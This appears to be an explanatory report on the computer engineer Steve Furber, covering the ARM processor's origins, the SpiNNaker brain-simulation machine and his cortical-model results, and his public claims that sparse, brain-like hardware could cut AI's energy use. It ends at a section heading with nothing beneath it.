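# Steve Furber's public lectures and interviews on brain-inspired computing and AI

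## Steve Furber, the history of ARM and the record of his talks

Steve Furber is a British computer engineer. In the 1980s he was a principal designer of the BBC Micro, a home computer that many British schools used to teach computing, and of the ARM processor, whose descendants run nearly all mobile phones. He later led the SpiNNaker project, which built a computer with about a million small ARM processors to simulate networks of brain cells. For more than a decade he has given lectures and interviews about this work and about what AI developers could learn from the brain.

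Furber read mathematics at Cambridge from 1971 and stayed for a PhD in aerodynamics. In his thesis he examined whether the way a tiny wasp flies, by clapping its wings together and peeling them apart, could be used to improve the blades of a jet engine. His hobby was computers. He joined a student society whose members built their own, and used a machine he had built by hand to write his thesis. "I have never lost my hobbyist enthusiasm for building machines," he told students in the University of York's *Professor Steve Furber*. Acorn Computers, a small Cambridge firm, recruited him from the society, first for evenings and weekends and then full time from October 1981. In August 1990 he left for the chair of computer engineering at the University of Manchester, which he held until he retired at the end of September 2023. Most of these details come from two long interviews, the Computer History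 Museum's *Oral History of Steve Furber* (2012) and the podcast *Steve's Story*, which he recorded in the week after his retirement.

Furber's talks use a few terms from biology. A neuron is a brain cell that sends signals, and a synapse is the junction through which it influences another cell. Most neurons communicate by spikes, brief electrical pulses. In Arm's 2022 podcast *SpiNNaker 2*, he describes a spike as a cell going "ping", and a thought as a pattern of pings in space and time. A spiking neural network is a computer model whose units send such pulses at particular moments, whereas the networks behind most of today's AI pass on numbers at every step.

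Neuromorphic computing uses hardware whose design borrows from the brain. Furber (2023), in *Building Brains*, traces it to the American engineer Carver Mead, who noticed in the 1980s that the equations for electrons in a barely switched-on transistor resemble those for charged atoms flowing into a neuron. Furber applies the term to any analogue or digital design that takes some inspiration from the brain. The University of Liverpool's *Workshop on Theory of Neuromorphic Computing*, in June 2026, defined it more narrowly as spiking hardware that works only when a signal arrives and keeps memory close to computation.

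### How Acorn came to design a processor

The BBC Micro accompanied a BBC television series about computers. The BBC expected to sell 12,000, but Acorn eventually sold about 1.5 million. By 1983 Acorn needed a successor. The BBC Micro used an 8-bit processor, the 6502, and the industry was moving to 16 bits. Furber and his colleagues tried one 16-bit processor after another by plugging them into the BBC Micro, but they didn't like any of them.

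One complaint concerned interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current task and attend to a device, such as a disk drive with a byte of data ready to collect. In *Steve Furber at VCF 2013*, the transcript of a talk to vintage-computer enthusiasts, Furber gave the example of National Semiconductor's 32016, which could not respond to an interrupt until it had finished the instruction it was running. Its divide instruction took 360 clock cycles. At 6 MHz, or six cycles per microsecond, the wait could last 60 microseconds. A single-density floppy disk delivered a byte every 64 microseconds, which left just enough time, but a double-density disk delivered one every 32. A second byte could therefore arrive before the processor had collected the first, and Acorn would have had to add extra hardware to catch the data. The ARM's longest wait was a few microseconds.

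The other complaint was about memory, the most expensive part of a small computer. Acorn's experiments had convinced Furber that a processor's speed depends mainly on its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can move in and out of memory each second. The 16-bit chips could not keep up with ordinary memory chips, so they would have wasted bandwidth that the customer had paid for.

Early in 1983 Hermann Hauser, Acorn's co-founder, brought in some papers from Berkeley and Stanford on reduced instruction set computing, or RISC. Most manufacturers were then adding increasingly complex instructions to bring processors closer to programming languages. The RISC researchers used a few simple instructions and left the rest to the compiler, the software that translates programs for the machine. Furber found the Berkeley team as interesting as its idea, because a class of graduate students had designed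 a competitive processor in a year. National Semiconductor, with far more people, was on roughly its eighth revision of the 32016 processor and still had bugs to fix.

Acorn decided to design its own microprocessor after Furber and his colleague Sophie Wilson visited Phoenix, Arizona, in October 1983 to see the designers of a successor to the 6502. They expected a large, shiny office block but found a suburban bungalow, where schoolchildren helped with the chip layout in their summer holidays. Furber remembers telling Wilson on the way back that if these people could design a microprocessor, perhaps Acorn could too.

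Wilson designed the instruction set, the list of operations that programs can use. She had written Acorn's versions of the BASIC programming language and knew what such a language needs from a processor. Furber designed the microarchitecture, the arrangement of internal parts that carries out each instruction. He sketched the processor on paper, made fifty photocopies, and coloured in the parts that were busy at each step of each instruction. When something did not work, he changed the sketch and made new copies. He then wrote a working model of the whole processor in 808 lines of BASIC, and three chip designers turned his specifications into silicon.

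The first chips arrived on the morning of 26 April 1985, eighteen months after the Phoenix trip. After some trouble with the test board, they were running BASIC that afternoon, at 3 pm according to the Centre for Computing History's *The 40th Anniversary of the ARM 1 Chip*. The ARM had 25,000 transistors and, by Furber's account, outperformed a Motorola chip with ten times as many. In 2023 he said that it ran 25 times faster than the BBC Micro because it had 25 times the memory bandwidth. The figures he gave in 2012 imply a smaller bandwidth ratio of 16, since the BBC Micro's processor could fetch one byte two million times a second and an 8 MHz ARM could fetch four bytes at most eight million times a second.

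The low power consumption that later put ARM into phones was partly luck. Acorn wanted a cheap plastic package, which limited the chip to about one watt. The design software predicted power poorly, so the team left very wide safety margins, and the chip used less than a tenth of a watt.

### What he misjudged, and who should own ARM

Furber says he foresaw little of this. The RISC papers were public and the idea looked obviously right, so he and Wilson assumed that the big semiconductor companies would take it up and outcompete them. Acorn had about half a dozen people working on its processor, while a large firm could assign 200 or 300. They carried on because they would at least learn how to choose a processor to buy. But the industry dismissed RISC as an academic curiosity, and by Furber's account the large companies adopted it only very late in the decade. He told this story in much the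 same words in 2012, 2013 and 2023, and the three versions don't conflict.

He also failed to see how ARM could make money. Acorn sold mainly to British schools, so its income depended on the government's education budget, which could not pay for processor development indefinitely. During his last two years at Acorn, Furber drew up plans to move ARM into a separate company that would license the design and collect royalties. "None of the numbers worked," he said in Gazettabyte's *From 8-bit micros to modelling the brain*. The ARM took up only a small part of a chip, so each sale would earn very little, and nobody could imagine selling the millions the plan required. Royalties also arrive years after the design work they are supposed to fund.

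A month or two after Furber left, Apple approached Acorn. Apple wanted the ARM for its Newton handheld computer but did not want to depend on a competitor for its processor, so by the end of 1990 ARM was a separate joint venture. Robin Saxby, who ran the new company, solved the cash problem by charging customers an upfront fee in the order of millions of dollars, followed by royalties. The small size that had kept Furber's sums from working out then became a selling point, because it left room on a phone chip for everything else. Furber gives Saxby and the engineers who stayed much of the credit, and says he is "a long way from believing that it's all down to me". He thinks leaving when he did probably cost him a good deal of money, but says he does not regret it.

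Arm, as the company now writes its name, licenses designs to firms that compete with one another. In *Steve's Story*, Furber compares it to Switzerland because its business depends on not taking sides. He therefore thought the 2016 sale to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was a mistake, even though SoftBank did not compete directly with Arm's customers. He thought SoftBank never really knew what to do with the company. He considered its later attempt to sell Arm to Nvidia worse, because Nvidia does compete with those customers. Arm's decision in 2023 to list its shares in New York troubled him less, because more than half of its staff were still in Britain.

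Hauser, Furber's former colleague at Acorn, had made the same case when SoftBank announced the Nvidia deal. Fortune (2020) reported that he called it "an absolute disaster" on BBC radio and warned that it would destroy a business model built on independence. Regulators, who had no ties to Acorn, also worried about competition. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the purchase in 2021, and Nvidia withdrew the following February, citing "significant regulatory challenges", according to PC Gamer's *Rogue Arm China CEO says failed Nvidia buyout bid*.

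Furber adds that he is a technologist with no special insight into Arm's business decisions. Arm's decision, made by 2026, to launch its own processor has since complicated his argument. The Chip Letter's *Arm, the UK and Apple* relays the view that Arm had been safe from takeover by a big chip company because it sold no chips, and that it is now giving up that protection. If independence means not competing with your customers, Arm can lose it without changing owners, a possibility Furber did not raise in 2023.

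### From associative memory to neural networks

Furber spent the 1990s at Manchester working on asynchronous processors, which have no central clock and whose parts act only when there is something to do. By the end of the decade his group could build almost anything this way, but industry saw little need for the approach, and he began to look for another problem.

Furber was drawn towards the brain partly because he was disappointed with his own field. Over twenty years, processors had become about a thousand times faster but still struggled with things that people find easy. In 2012 he compared their abilities with those of his two-year-old granddaughter.

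The other influence was a technical puzzle about memory. In an ordinary computer memory, the processor looks up data by the number of its location. An associative memory instead compares an incoming pattern with everything it has stored, and responds only if it finds an exact match. Fast processors use such memories in their caches, the small stores that hold recently used data. Furber complained that they are brittle, because a slightly wrong input produces rubbish. A research grant that required its holders to start research in a new direction let him investigate *inexact* associative memories, which would tolerate small errors.

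He explained the idea to Gazettabyte geometrically. Each stored pattern is a point in a space with many dimensions, and an exact memory responds only at that point. To make the memory tolerate inexact inputs, the designer widens each point into a region that includes similar patterns but doesn't overlap too much with neighbouring regions.

In a small example (not Furber's own), each pattern is a row of eight values, each +1 or −1. There are 256 possible rows, and an exact memory accepts only the stored one. A memory that tolerates one wrong value accepts nine, because it also accepts the eight rows that differ from the stored row in one place. Such a memory can be built from a unit that multiplies each incoming value by the stored value in the same position and adds up the results. Every match contributes +1 and every mismatch −1, so with *d* mismatches the total is 8 − 2*d*. If the unit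 responds whenever the total reaches 6, it accepts at most one error. This unit is a textbook artificial neuron, since it weights its inputs, adds them up and responds when the total reaches a threshold.

In *Steve’s Story*, Furber says of his group's work, "Every way we looked at that problem we were reinventing neural networks." The example shows why, though it involves no spikes and nothing specific to biology. Modelling real brains was a separate choice, which he explains by a suspicion that brains might easily do things that are hard for computers. The plan for SpiNNaker took shape in 2004 and 2005, partly during a sabbatical at Sun Microsystems' laboratories in California.

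### The talks and interviews

The interviews contain more of Furber's own words than the other sources. Besides the transcripts already mentioned, they include Archives of IT's *Professor Dr Steve Furber* (2018), a career interview by the technology writer Richard Sharpe. He has also been a podcast guest on Metacast's *Neuromorphic Computers, Machines Simulating the Brain with Steve Furber* (2019), Brains and Machines' *ARM Inventor Steve Furber on SpiNNaker 1, 2, and Beyond* (2023) and MacroFab's *Embarrassingly Parallel Computing* (2024). Brains and Machines also released *Fixing AI’s Bottlenecks* (2026), a panel on neuromorphic engineering that Furber sat on at the University of Manchester that year.

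Hosts' summaries need to be read with more care. Gazettabyte, for instance, describes a machine made of a million SpiNNaker chips, but Furber's figure is a million processor cores, with 18 to a chip.

His lectures on machines and brains go back at least to IET's *Building Robot Brains* (2010), a 22-minute talk at a robotics symposium. He has repeated "Building Brains" more than any other. The abstract for the University of Glasgow's *Building Brains* (2012) began with the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who had speculated about machines that emulate human thinking. According to the abstract, computers could now search the internet in a second or two, but they had moved towards "common sense" far more slowly than Turing anticipated. It suggested that this was perhaps because nobody yet understood how the brain processes information, and that computer models of the brain might help to find out.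 Almost the same text accompanied Imperial College London's *Building Brain* and Chartable's *Prof. Steve Furber*, a recording in a series about Turing.

In 2015 Furber gave the Lovelace Lecture of the British Computer Society, now known as BCS. The society's summary drops the earlier "perhaps" and has him arguing that until people understand natural intelligence, all discussion of machine intelligence and the "singularity" is specious. The same text later appeared under other titles, so the title of a Furber lecture is a poor guide to its argument. bluedot's *Steve Furber*, a festival listing, used the text for "Building Brains", and the University of Waterloo used it for "The SpiNNaker Project".

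A later abstract from Imperial College London starts with Carver Mead and does not mention Turing. It then covers neuromorphic chips from IBM and Intel, and emphasizes the electricity that conventional neural networks consume. It describes the hope that brain-like hardware will reduce that consumption as "so far unsubstantiated by compelling evidence". The September 2023 version of "Building Brains" also starts with Mead and does not compare computers with human thinking.

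All these versions share the idea that science does not know how the brain processes information, and that a large enough computer could help to find out. The reason given for pursuing this has shifted from what computers cannot do to the resources needed to run AI. Different audiences may explain part of this shift, since Glasgow advertised a public lecture and the 2023 talk was for a specialist workshop. The newer emphasis is even stronger in the announcement of the Royal Society's *Innovating technologies for neuromorphic computing* (2026), which describes AI's growing demand for computing power as unsustainable. Furber was one of five organisers of that meeting, so the wording is not his alone, and the society published the announcement before there was a programme of speakers.

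The other four lectures in the table below include a Royal Institution version of "Building Brains", which appears in Chartable's *Data Science Insights*, and the IET's *SpiNNaker and the Human Brain Project*. There is also a 2018 talk to the Manchester branch of BCS, written up as *From ARMS to Brains*, and an ARM anniversary event. *CCH delighted to receive £25k donation as it marks the 40th Anniversary* (Lizzie, 2025) describes the anniversary event.

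| Date | Appearance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2010 | "Building Robot Brains", London | IET |
| 3 February 2012 | Oral history interview | Computer History Museum |
| 19 October 2012 | "Building Brains", Glasgow | University of Glasgow |
| 6 or 7 July 2013 | Vintage Computer Festival, Leicestershire | Furber |
| 17 June 2015 | "Building Brains", Royal Institution | Chartable |
| 2015 | Lovelace Lecture | BCS |
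| June 2016 or June 2017 | SpiNNaker lecture, Manchester | IET |
| May 2018 | "From ARMS to Brains", Manchester | *From ARMS to Brains* |
| 15 June 2018 | Career interview, London | Archives of IT |
| 2 October 2019 | Mind & Machine podcast | Metacast |
| 2022 | Arm podcast, with Christian Mayr of TU Dresden | Arm |
| Mid-2023 | Two-part interview at his home | Gazettabyte |
| 11 September 2023 | "Building Brains", specialist workshop | Furber |
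| Early October 2023 | Retirement interview | *Steve’s Story* |
| 17 November 2023 (release) | Brains and Machines podcast | Brains and Machines |
| 28 June 2024 | Circuit Break podcast | MacroFab |
| 26 April 2025 | 40th anniversary of the first ARM chip | Lizzie |
| February 2026 | Panel, University of Manchester | Brains and Machines |
| 23–25 November 2026 | Royal Society meeting (as organiser) | Royal Society |

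Some of these dates are inferred from other evidence. The transcript of the 2013 talk is dated 6 July, but Furber thanked his audience for missing the Wimbledon men's final, which took place on the 7th. The IET gives both June 2016 and June 2017 for its lecture. 2017 seems more likely, because SpiNNaker had been under construction for ten years according to the abstract, and for eight according to the 2015 Lovelace summary. Gazettabyte's interview is undated, but it describes Furber as approaching retirement and mentions that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had recently left Google, which happened in May 2023. The Brains and Machines interview came out in November 2023, but the hosts describe Furber as still preparing to leave the university, so he probably recorded it by September. The interview on Podbean (2025), dated April 2025, is a re-release of an older one.

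The best clue to when the undated lectures took place is the number of ARM chips given in Furber's biography, which organisers seem to have updated as the total rose. Furber put the total at 30 billion in early 2012 and 44 billion in mid-2013, and it passed 200 billion in 2021. The bluedot listing gives 75 billion and describes the million-core machine as unfinished, so that talk belongs between 2013 and 2018. Imperial's abstract about electricity gives 120 billion and describes the machine as finished, so that talk belongs between 2018 and 2021. The biography for Imperial's earlier talk gives no total, but the latest honour it lists dates from 2012. The Waterloo talk remains undated.

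## SpiNNaker: how he explains the machine and what he says it achieved

Furber presents SpiNNaker as the answer to a communication problem. A neuron in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, typically sends its signals, called spikes, to between 5,000 and 10,000 others (its fan-out). *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), a review that Furber co-wrote, describes a model of one small patch of cortex whose neurons together produce about 247,000 spikes per second. Each spike goes to nearly 3,900 other neurons in the patch, which makes almost a billion deliveries every second. Most parallel computers handle this traffic badly because their networks are suited to moving large blocks of data from one processor to another, whereas a spike is a tiny message with thousands of destinations.

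### How a spike crosses the machine

The brain has about a quadrillion connections, too many for anyone to build a separate wire for each. But electronic signals travel much faster than nerve impulses, so many connections can share one wire. Furber outlined this principle to Gazettabyte, and *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) describes the mechanism in detail.

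When a model neuron fires, its core sends out a small packet with the neuron's identifying number. Each chip has a router with a table of where packets from that neuron should go next, so the packet contains no list of destinations. The router can send it to some of the chip's own cores, to any of six neighbouring chips, or to several of these at once, making copies where the routes divide. Each router adds about half a microsecond, so a packet can pass through hundreds of chips and still arrive within a millisecond, which is fast enough for most purposes on the brain's timescale.

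The receiving core uses the number to find a list in the chip's memory. The list shows which of the core's own neurons have a synapse from the sender, how strong each synapse is and how long the signal should take. The core adds these inputs to its running totals. At regular intervals a timer prompts it to update its neurons, in the simplest case with an equation for a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron:

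τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + RI

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting level, I the incoming current and R the cell's electrical resistance. The constant τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. If enough input arrives before the voltage leaks away, V passes a threshold and the neuron fires. The core then resets the voltage and sends a new packet.

Furber's group spent a long time trying to design small fixed circuits for such equations. They gave up, he told Arm, because neuroscientists kept changing their models, especially the rules for how synapses change during learning. Software can be updated when the models change. Christian Mayr, who leads the partner group at TU Dresden, had run into the same problem. His team streamlined chips for particular models, but by the time the chips arrived, the theorists were using different ones. Brain models also split easily into many small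 pieces, which favours a large number of simple processors over a few powerful ones. Furber therefore chose a low-end ARM core.

This flexibility has a drawback. Knight and Nowotny (2018) point out in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions* that a core busy handling incoming spikes has less time to update neurons, so it can hold fewer of them.

### How much of a brain fits

The full machine has 57,600 chips with 18 cores each, or 1,036,800 cores. At the usual 1,000 neurons per core, it could model about a billion neurons, roughly 1% of the 100 billion in a human brain.

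The figure of 1,000 neurons per core does not hold for detailed models. In their simulation of the cortical patch, Rhodes and colleagues put only 64 neurons on each core that updated neurons, while most of the chip's other cores handled incoming spikes. That left 192 to 256 neurons per chip. At that density the whole machine would hold between 11 and 15 million neurons, little more than a hundredth of 1% of the number in a human brain. The cortical model is harder to run than anything the designers had planned for, with ten times as many synapses per neuron and time steps of 0.1 milliseconds instead of 1. But a core could not handle 1,000 of these neurons even with the longer step, because updating each one took 1.05 microseconds and the updates alone would fill the entire millisecond, leaving no time to process spikes. The billion is best understood as an upper limit for very simple neurons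 with light spike traffic.

### Building with parts that fail

A machine of this size never has all its parts working at once, so Furber's team designed the hardware and software to keep running when parts fail. The cortical simulation ran on a section of 576 chips, where almost 3% of the 10,368 cores had failed, leaving 10,085. The boards' clocks also ran at slightly different speeds, so a master core had to send a correction signal every two seconds.

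Radiation causes other faults. Furber says in *Steve's Story* that the machine contains about ten square metres of silicon, which makes it a "pretty good radiation detector". A particle that strikes a memory cell can flip a stored bit. The team expected this in the separate memory chips, which hold most of the data, but never saw it there. After a German professor asked about the problem, they found it in the small memories on the processor chips, at a rate of two or three flips an hour across the machine. A single chip would have a flip only every two or three years, so a small prototype might never have revealed the problem.

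Furber also warns that a team with working hardware is "about 10% of the way there", because it still has to write the software. SpiNNaker's history supports him, since its best-known result came from running new software on old chips. Five staff took five years to design the chip, and the first ones arrived in 2010. A half-million-core machine opened in 2016 and the full one in 2018. He told Gazettabyte that "no users were troubled" by having only half a million cores, and better software mattered more.

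### The cortical model

Much of SpiNNaker's later work was part of the Human Brain Project, a European Union programme that ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €1 billion. According to Mayr, it combined two proposals, one for detailed brain simulations and one for brain-inspired hardware. Furber stayed on past 70 to see it through and retired on the day it finished. The project also led to what he calls a "friendly competition" between Manchester, the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany and a group at the University of Sussex that used graphics processors.

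They competed on a model from Jülich that represents all the neurons and synapses under one square millimetre of cortex. It has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, in four layers. It is the smallest network with both a realistic number of synapses per neuron and a realistic chance that any two neurons connect. Larger pieces of cortex are less densely connected, so they should be easier to simulate for their size.

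The first comparison went badly for SpiNNaker. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker...* (van Albada, Rowley and colleagues, 2018) found that SpiNNaker ran 20 times slower than real time, taking 20 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. Finer time steps slowed it tenfold, and heavy input traffic doubled that. Jülich's NEST software, on a conventional cluster, was about three times slower than real time at best. Both systems reproduced the expected statistics of spiking, and at the cluster's most efficient setting they used almost the same energy for each spike delivered to a synapse. Later that year, Knight and Nowotny ran the same model on a single graphics processor at about half real-time speed, using an estimated twelfth of SpiNNaker's energy. They also noted that SpiNNaker had needed about ten hours to load the model.

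Rhodes and colleagues then split up the work of each core, which had previously updated its neurons and processed all the spikes they received. In the new version, one core updated 64 neurons, three others handled the incoming spikes, and in one variant a fifth generated random background input. The model now ran in real time and used about a tenth of the earlier energy. *Building on models* (Plesser, Davison and colleagues, 2025) reports that loading fell to about eight minutes once the cores generated their own data.

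To keep to time, SpiNNaker discarded any spikes that a core had not processed by the end of a step. This lost between 0.8% and 3% of synaptic events, with little effect on the overall statistics. Discarding them ensured that every 0.1-millisecond step finished within 0.1 milliseconds, which is a stricter standard than average speed. A robot that depends on the simulation would need that regularity. The team also ran the model for 12 hours without a break.

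Kurth, Senk and colleagues soon beat the real-time record with one ordinary server, as *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) reports, and graphics processors were even faster.

| System | Year | Seconds to simulate one second | Microjoules per synaptic event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | 2018 | 20 | 5.9 | van Albada and colleagues |
| Cluster, most efficient setting | 2018 | 4.6 | 5.8 | van Albada and colleagues |
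| Cluster, fastest setting | 2018 | 2.5 | 9.9 | Senk and colleagues |
| Tesla V100 graphics processor | 2018 | 1.8 | 0.47 (estimate) | Senk and colleagues |
| SpiNNaker, new software | 2019 | 1 | 0.60–0.63 | Rhodes and colleagues |
| Titan RTX graphics processor | 2021 | 0.70 | not given | Kurth and colleagues |
| One server with 128 cores | 2021 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Kurth and colleagues |
| IBM INC-3000, reconfigurable chips | 2022 | 0.25 | 0.28 | Senk and colleagues |
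| RTX 4090 graphics processor | 2023 | 0.27 | 0.07 | Senk and colleagues |
| neuroAIx, 35 reconfigurable chips | 2023 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Senk and colleagues |

Senk and colleagues list 4.4 microjoules for SpiNNaker's 2018 run, but the original paper gives 5.9. In the original paper, 4.4 is the figure for the cluster without its network switch.

### Whether the architecture deserves the credit

In October 2023 Furber said that SpiNNaker had been the first machine to run this model in real time, even though its chips were much older than its rivals'. He said this "kind of suggests" that the architecture has advantages. SpiNNaker was first, but by the time he spoke the server and a graphics processor had been faster for two years, and he mentioned neither.

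The age of SpiNNaker's chips still counts in his favour. Their features measure 130 nanometres, compared with 12 for the 2018 graphics processor. Senk and colleagues reason that halving the feature size fits four times as many transistors into the same area, so a program that uses them all should run four times faster. Results on conventional processors roughly follow this rule. If the rule held back to 130 nanometres, a graphics processor with features of that size would have been about 117 times slower and would have needed more than 200 seconds to simulate each second of activity, compared with one second for SpiNNaker.

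But SpiNNaker spread the model over at least 318 chips, and the graphics processor was a single chip, so the extra silicon could explain much of that gap. The better evidence for Furber's view is that adding chips helped at all. Adding machines to the Jülich cluster could not get it past about a third of real-time speed, because the machines spent too long exchanging spikes. SpiNNaker's network let hundreds of slow chips work together without that delay. The neuroAIx result also supports him. Its designers developed a communication network specially for brain models and reached 20 times real-time speed with chips from an older generation than the fastest graphics processors.

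The result supports his claim about communication, but it doesn't make SpiNNaker the better machine to use. By 2023 a gaming graphics card ran the same model almost four times faster, using about an eighth of the energy. Overhead was part of SpiNNaker's problem, because keeping the boards switched on took three-quarters of its energy. The whole system drew about 550 watts to simulate one square millimetre of cortex, while Rhodes and colleagues estimate that the entire human cortex uses about 12 watts.

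### What it did for brain science

The "Building Brains" abstracts of the early 2010s presented large computer models as a way to find out how the brain processes information. Furber still hoped for this in 2022, when he told Arm that understanding the cortex would be a huge advance in human knowledge and might help to treat brain diseases. He had heard that these diseases cost developed economies more than diabetes, heart disease and cancer combined.

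The following year, Furber said in *Steve's Story* that nobody could truthfully say SpiNNaker had "transformed our understanding of the brain", and that its contributions had been "far more modest". Other groups had used it to test hypotheses and new learning rules. He told Gazettabyte that the machine had the potential to deliver radical insights but had not yet done so, "which is a bit disappointing for me".

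He attributes this to the state of neuroscience. The neurons in the cortical model fire at realistic rates, but nobody knows how its inputs encode information or what its outputs mean, so researchers can check little beyond whether the spikes look right. Furber thinks they will have to combine models like this one into models of whole brains before they can test them properly.

That would need a big machine, but there is little sign that size has been the obstacle so far. The cortical model ran on 1% of SpiNNaker, and users had not filled half of the machine. Researchers cannot learn what a spike pattern means just by using a faster or larger computer. In this respect, the project has given only weak support to the hope behind Furber's early lectures that enough computing power would help reveal how the brain works.

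The Jülich model has been more productive. Plesser and colleagues report two common criticisms, that it performs no function and that it lacks some of the slow activity seen in real brains. They reply that its makers wanted a generic model based on anatomical data, to complement the many models that researchers had engineered for particular functions. By March 2024, 52 peer-reviewed studies had used it as a building block. Researchers in Japan linked two copies to study how attention affects vision, but that work was part of a programme for a conventional supercomputer. SpiNNaker has mainly shown how fast the model can run.

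### SpiNNaker2 and the position in 2026

The Manchester machine has been easier to defend as a service. Researchers anywhere can submit jobs to it for free, and in 2022 Furber said it had about 450 users. It kept running through the pandemic, when nobody could enter the building. Interviewed by Scallan (2026) for *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, Oliver Rhodes, who led the real-time paper, describes SpiNNaker as part of the "heritage" that Manchester's current neuromorphic research builds on. He also says the brain is hard to use as a blueprint because much about it remains unknown.

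Development has moved to Dresden. SpiNNaker2 keeps the basic plan but has 22-nanometre features and 152 cores per chip. Furber says that one chip outperforms a board of 48 old ones. Such a board has 864 cores, so each new core must do the work of about six old ones. Part of the gain comes from special circuits for exponentials, logarithms and random numbers, which brain models use constantly. Each core can also adjust its voltage and speed to the work arriving in each time step. Memory throughout the chip now corrects its own errors, a change prompted by the radiation problem in Manchester. The designers also added hardware for the multiplications in conventional neural networks, so the new chip is less specialised than the old one.

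Some published reports of the Dresden machine's cost, size and completion date are wrong. Gazettabyte reports a grant of "$8.8 billion" for a computer with 10 million SpiNNaker2 devices. The grant, announced in 2019, was €8 million, or about $8.8 million, and the 10 million were cores, which Gazettabyte again confuses with chips. A picture caption in *Steve's Story* gives 2022 as the completion date of the 10-million-core machine, but in the interview itself, a year after that date, Furber says that Dresden has only individual chips and will assemble about five million cores "over the next year or so". The machine went into operation in April 2025.

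Mayr said in 2022 that SpiNNaker2 might support up to 10 billion neurons, about a tenth of a human brain. That again works out to 1,000 neurons per core on 10 million cores. At the same ratio, half as many cores would support 5 billion neurons, but a demanding simulation can fall far below such estimates, as the cortical model did.

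## The claim that sparse, brain-like computing would cut AI's energy use

Furber also hopes that brain-like machines will run AI on less electricity. A human brain uses roughly 20 to 25 watts. Mainstream AI, his term for deep learning on conventional processors, uses far more. In 2023 he told Gazettabyte that training a leading network takes weeks and consumes vast amounts of power.

Furber attributes the brain's efficiency mainly to sparsity. Each neuron connects to only a small share of the others, and few neurons are active at any moment. Event-driven hardware takes advantage of the quiet periods by working, and using energy, only when a signal arrives. According to *Breaking the memory wall*, an explainer on AI hardware, such chips also save power by moving much less data.

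### From an open question to a factor of a thousand

Furber has made this argument more firmly over time. Around 2020, the abstract of his Imperial College lecture still described the hoped-for savings as unproven. In 2022 he told Arm that neuromorphic technology might complement mainstream AI and in some cases displace it. He gave the modest example of a device that must listen all day for a phrase such as "Hey Siri" on very little power. He added that the field still had to find its "killer application". A year later, when Gazettabyte asked whether machines like SpiNNaker would affect mainstream AI, he replied, "It's still an open question."

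He was much more definite in February 2026, on a Manchester panel later broadcast by the EE Times podcast Brains and Machines. The chair, Sunny Bains of University College London, had mentioned that the number of connections in a fully connected network grows with the square of the number of neurons. According to a machine-made transcript, Furber answered that anyone with a fully connected network is "doing it wrong". In biology, he said, only a few percent of the possible connections exist and only a few percent of neurons are active at once. He said that today's AI computes everything all the time and so wastes about a thousand times the energy required.

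This figure is an estimate of how much energy AI wastes, and no machine has yet saved that much. In the same answer, Furber said the bottlenecks are now in algorithms. In *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026), which appeared five months later, Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, including Furber, acknowledge that demonstrations of neuromorphic hardware still lag behind mainstream AI.

### Where the thousand could come from

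Furber did not derive the figure on the panel, but his percentages give a similar one. The calculation below is a reconstruction, not his own.

Take a network of 10,000 neurons in which every neuron connects to every other and to itself. If all of them are active, one step takes 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million operations. Now suppose that only 3% of the neurons are active and that each has only 3% of the possible connections. Then 300 neurons each send a signal to 300 others, which takes 90,000 operations, about 1,100 times fewer. In general, if a share *c* of the connections exists and a share *a* of the neurons is active, the number of operations falls by a factor of

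1 / (*c* × *a*)

The factor depends on the two percentages, not on the size of the network. If both are 2%, the factor is 2,500, and if both are 5%, it is 400.

The share of active neurons also depends on how long a "moment" lasts. In the Jülich model of the cortex, each neuron connects to about 5% of the others and fires about three times a second. Roughly 3% of the neurons fire in any hundredth of a second, but only 0.3% in any thousandth. The formula gives a factor of about 670 in the first case and 6,700 in the second. Furber's thousand is a reasonable order of magnitude for operations, but we can't derive an exact number from biology.

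The example also assumes that the sparse network can be as accurate as the dense one with the same number of neurons. If it needed ten times as many, it would perform 9 million operations per step, and its advantage over the original dense network would shrink to a factor of 11.

### Why energy falls by less

A machine also spends energy on things other than these operations. If the operations account for 90% of its consumption, the other 10% would remain even if sparsity removed nearly all of them, so the total could fall by a factor of ten at most. For the 1,100-fold cut in operations to cut energy use a thousandfold, the operations would have to account for 99.99% of the original consumption.

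A sparse network also needs memory to record where its connections lead. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model in which about 35% of the connection strengths, or weights, are zero. Storing only the non-zero weights and their positions would take about 7.5 times as much memory as storing all the weights, including the zeros. The chip can still save energy by skipping calculations with zeros, but the model takes up no less space.

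A sparse system also has to route signals to scattered destinations. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and they often gain little from zeros scattered through a block.

Hardware also uses power when it is idle. Scholze and colleagues measured SpiNNaker2 at its lower voltage and found that it drew 425 milliwatts with all 152 cores running a standard test program and 235 milliwatts with every core asleep. Eliminating all the work would therefore save less than half the power, unless the chip also switched its cores off, which reduced consumption to 75 milliwatts.

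In their test with a spiking network that recognises hand gestures, the low-voltage setting used 2.0 joules, about twice as much as the high-voltage setting, because the slower cores took three times as long and the chip drew power throughout. Raising a core's voltage only when many spikes arrived used the least energy, 0.74 joules. This event-driven control gave a modest saving of 28% compared with running at high voltage all the time. A device that waits for a gesture or a spoken phrase benefits more from low idle power than a data centre does, because a data centre can fill idle time with other people's requests.

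After the panel, Bains added that sparse hardware saves energy only when the signal is sparse, and that if a system must also handle dense signals, it can be easier to design for those from the start. She did not endorse this approach, but thought it explained why the switch to sparse hardware is hard. Ralph Etienne-Cummings of Johns Hopkins University replied that every signal is sparse once engineers find the right way to represent it. Continuous speech, for example, becomes a series of separate phonemes. Even if he is right, somebody still has to find that representation for each kind of data, and the conversion takes energy.

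### How much sparsity AI already uses

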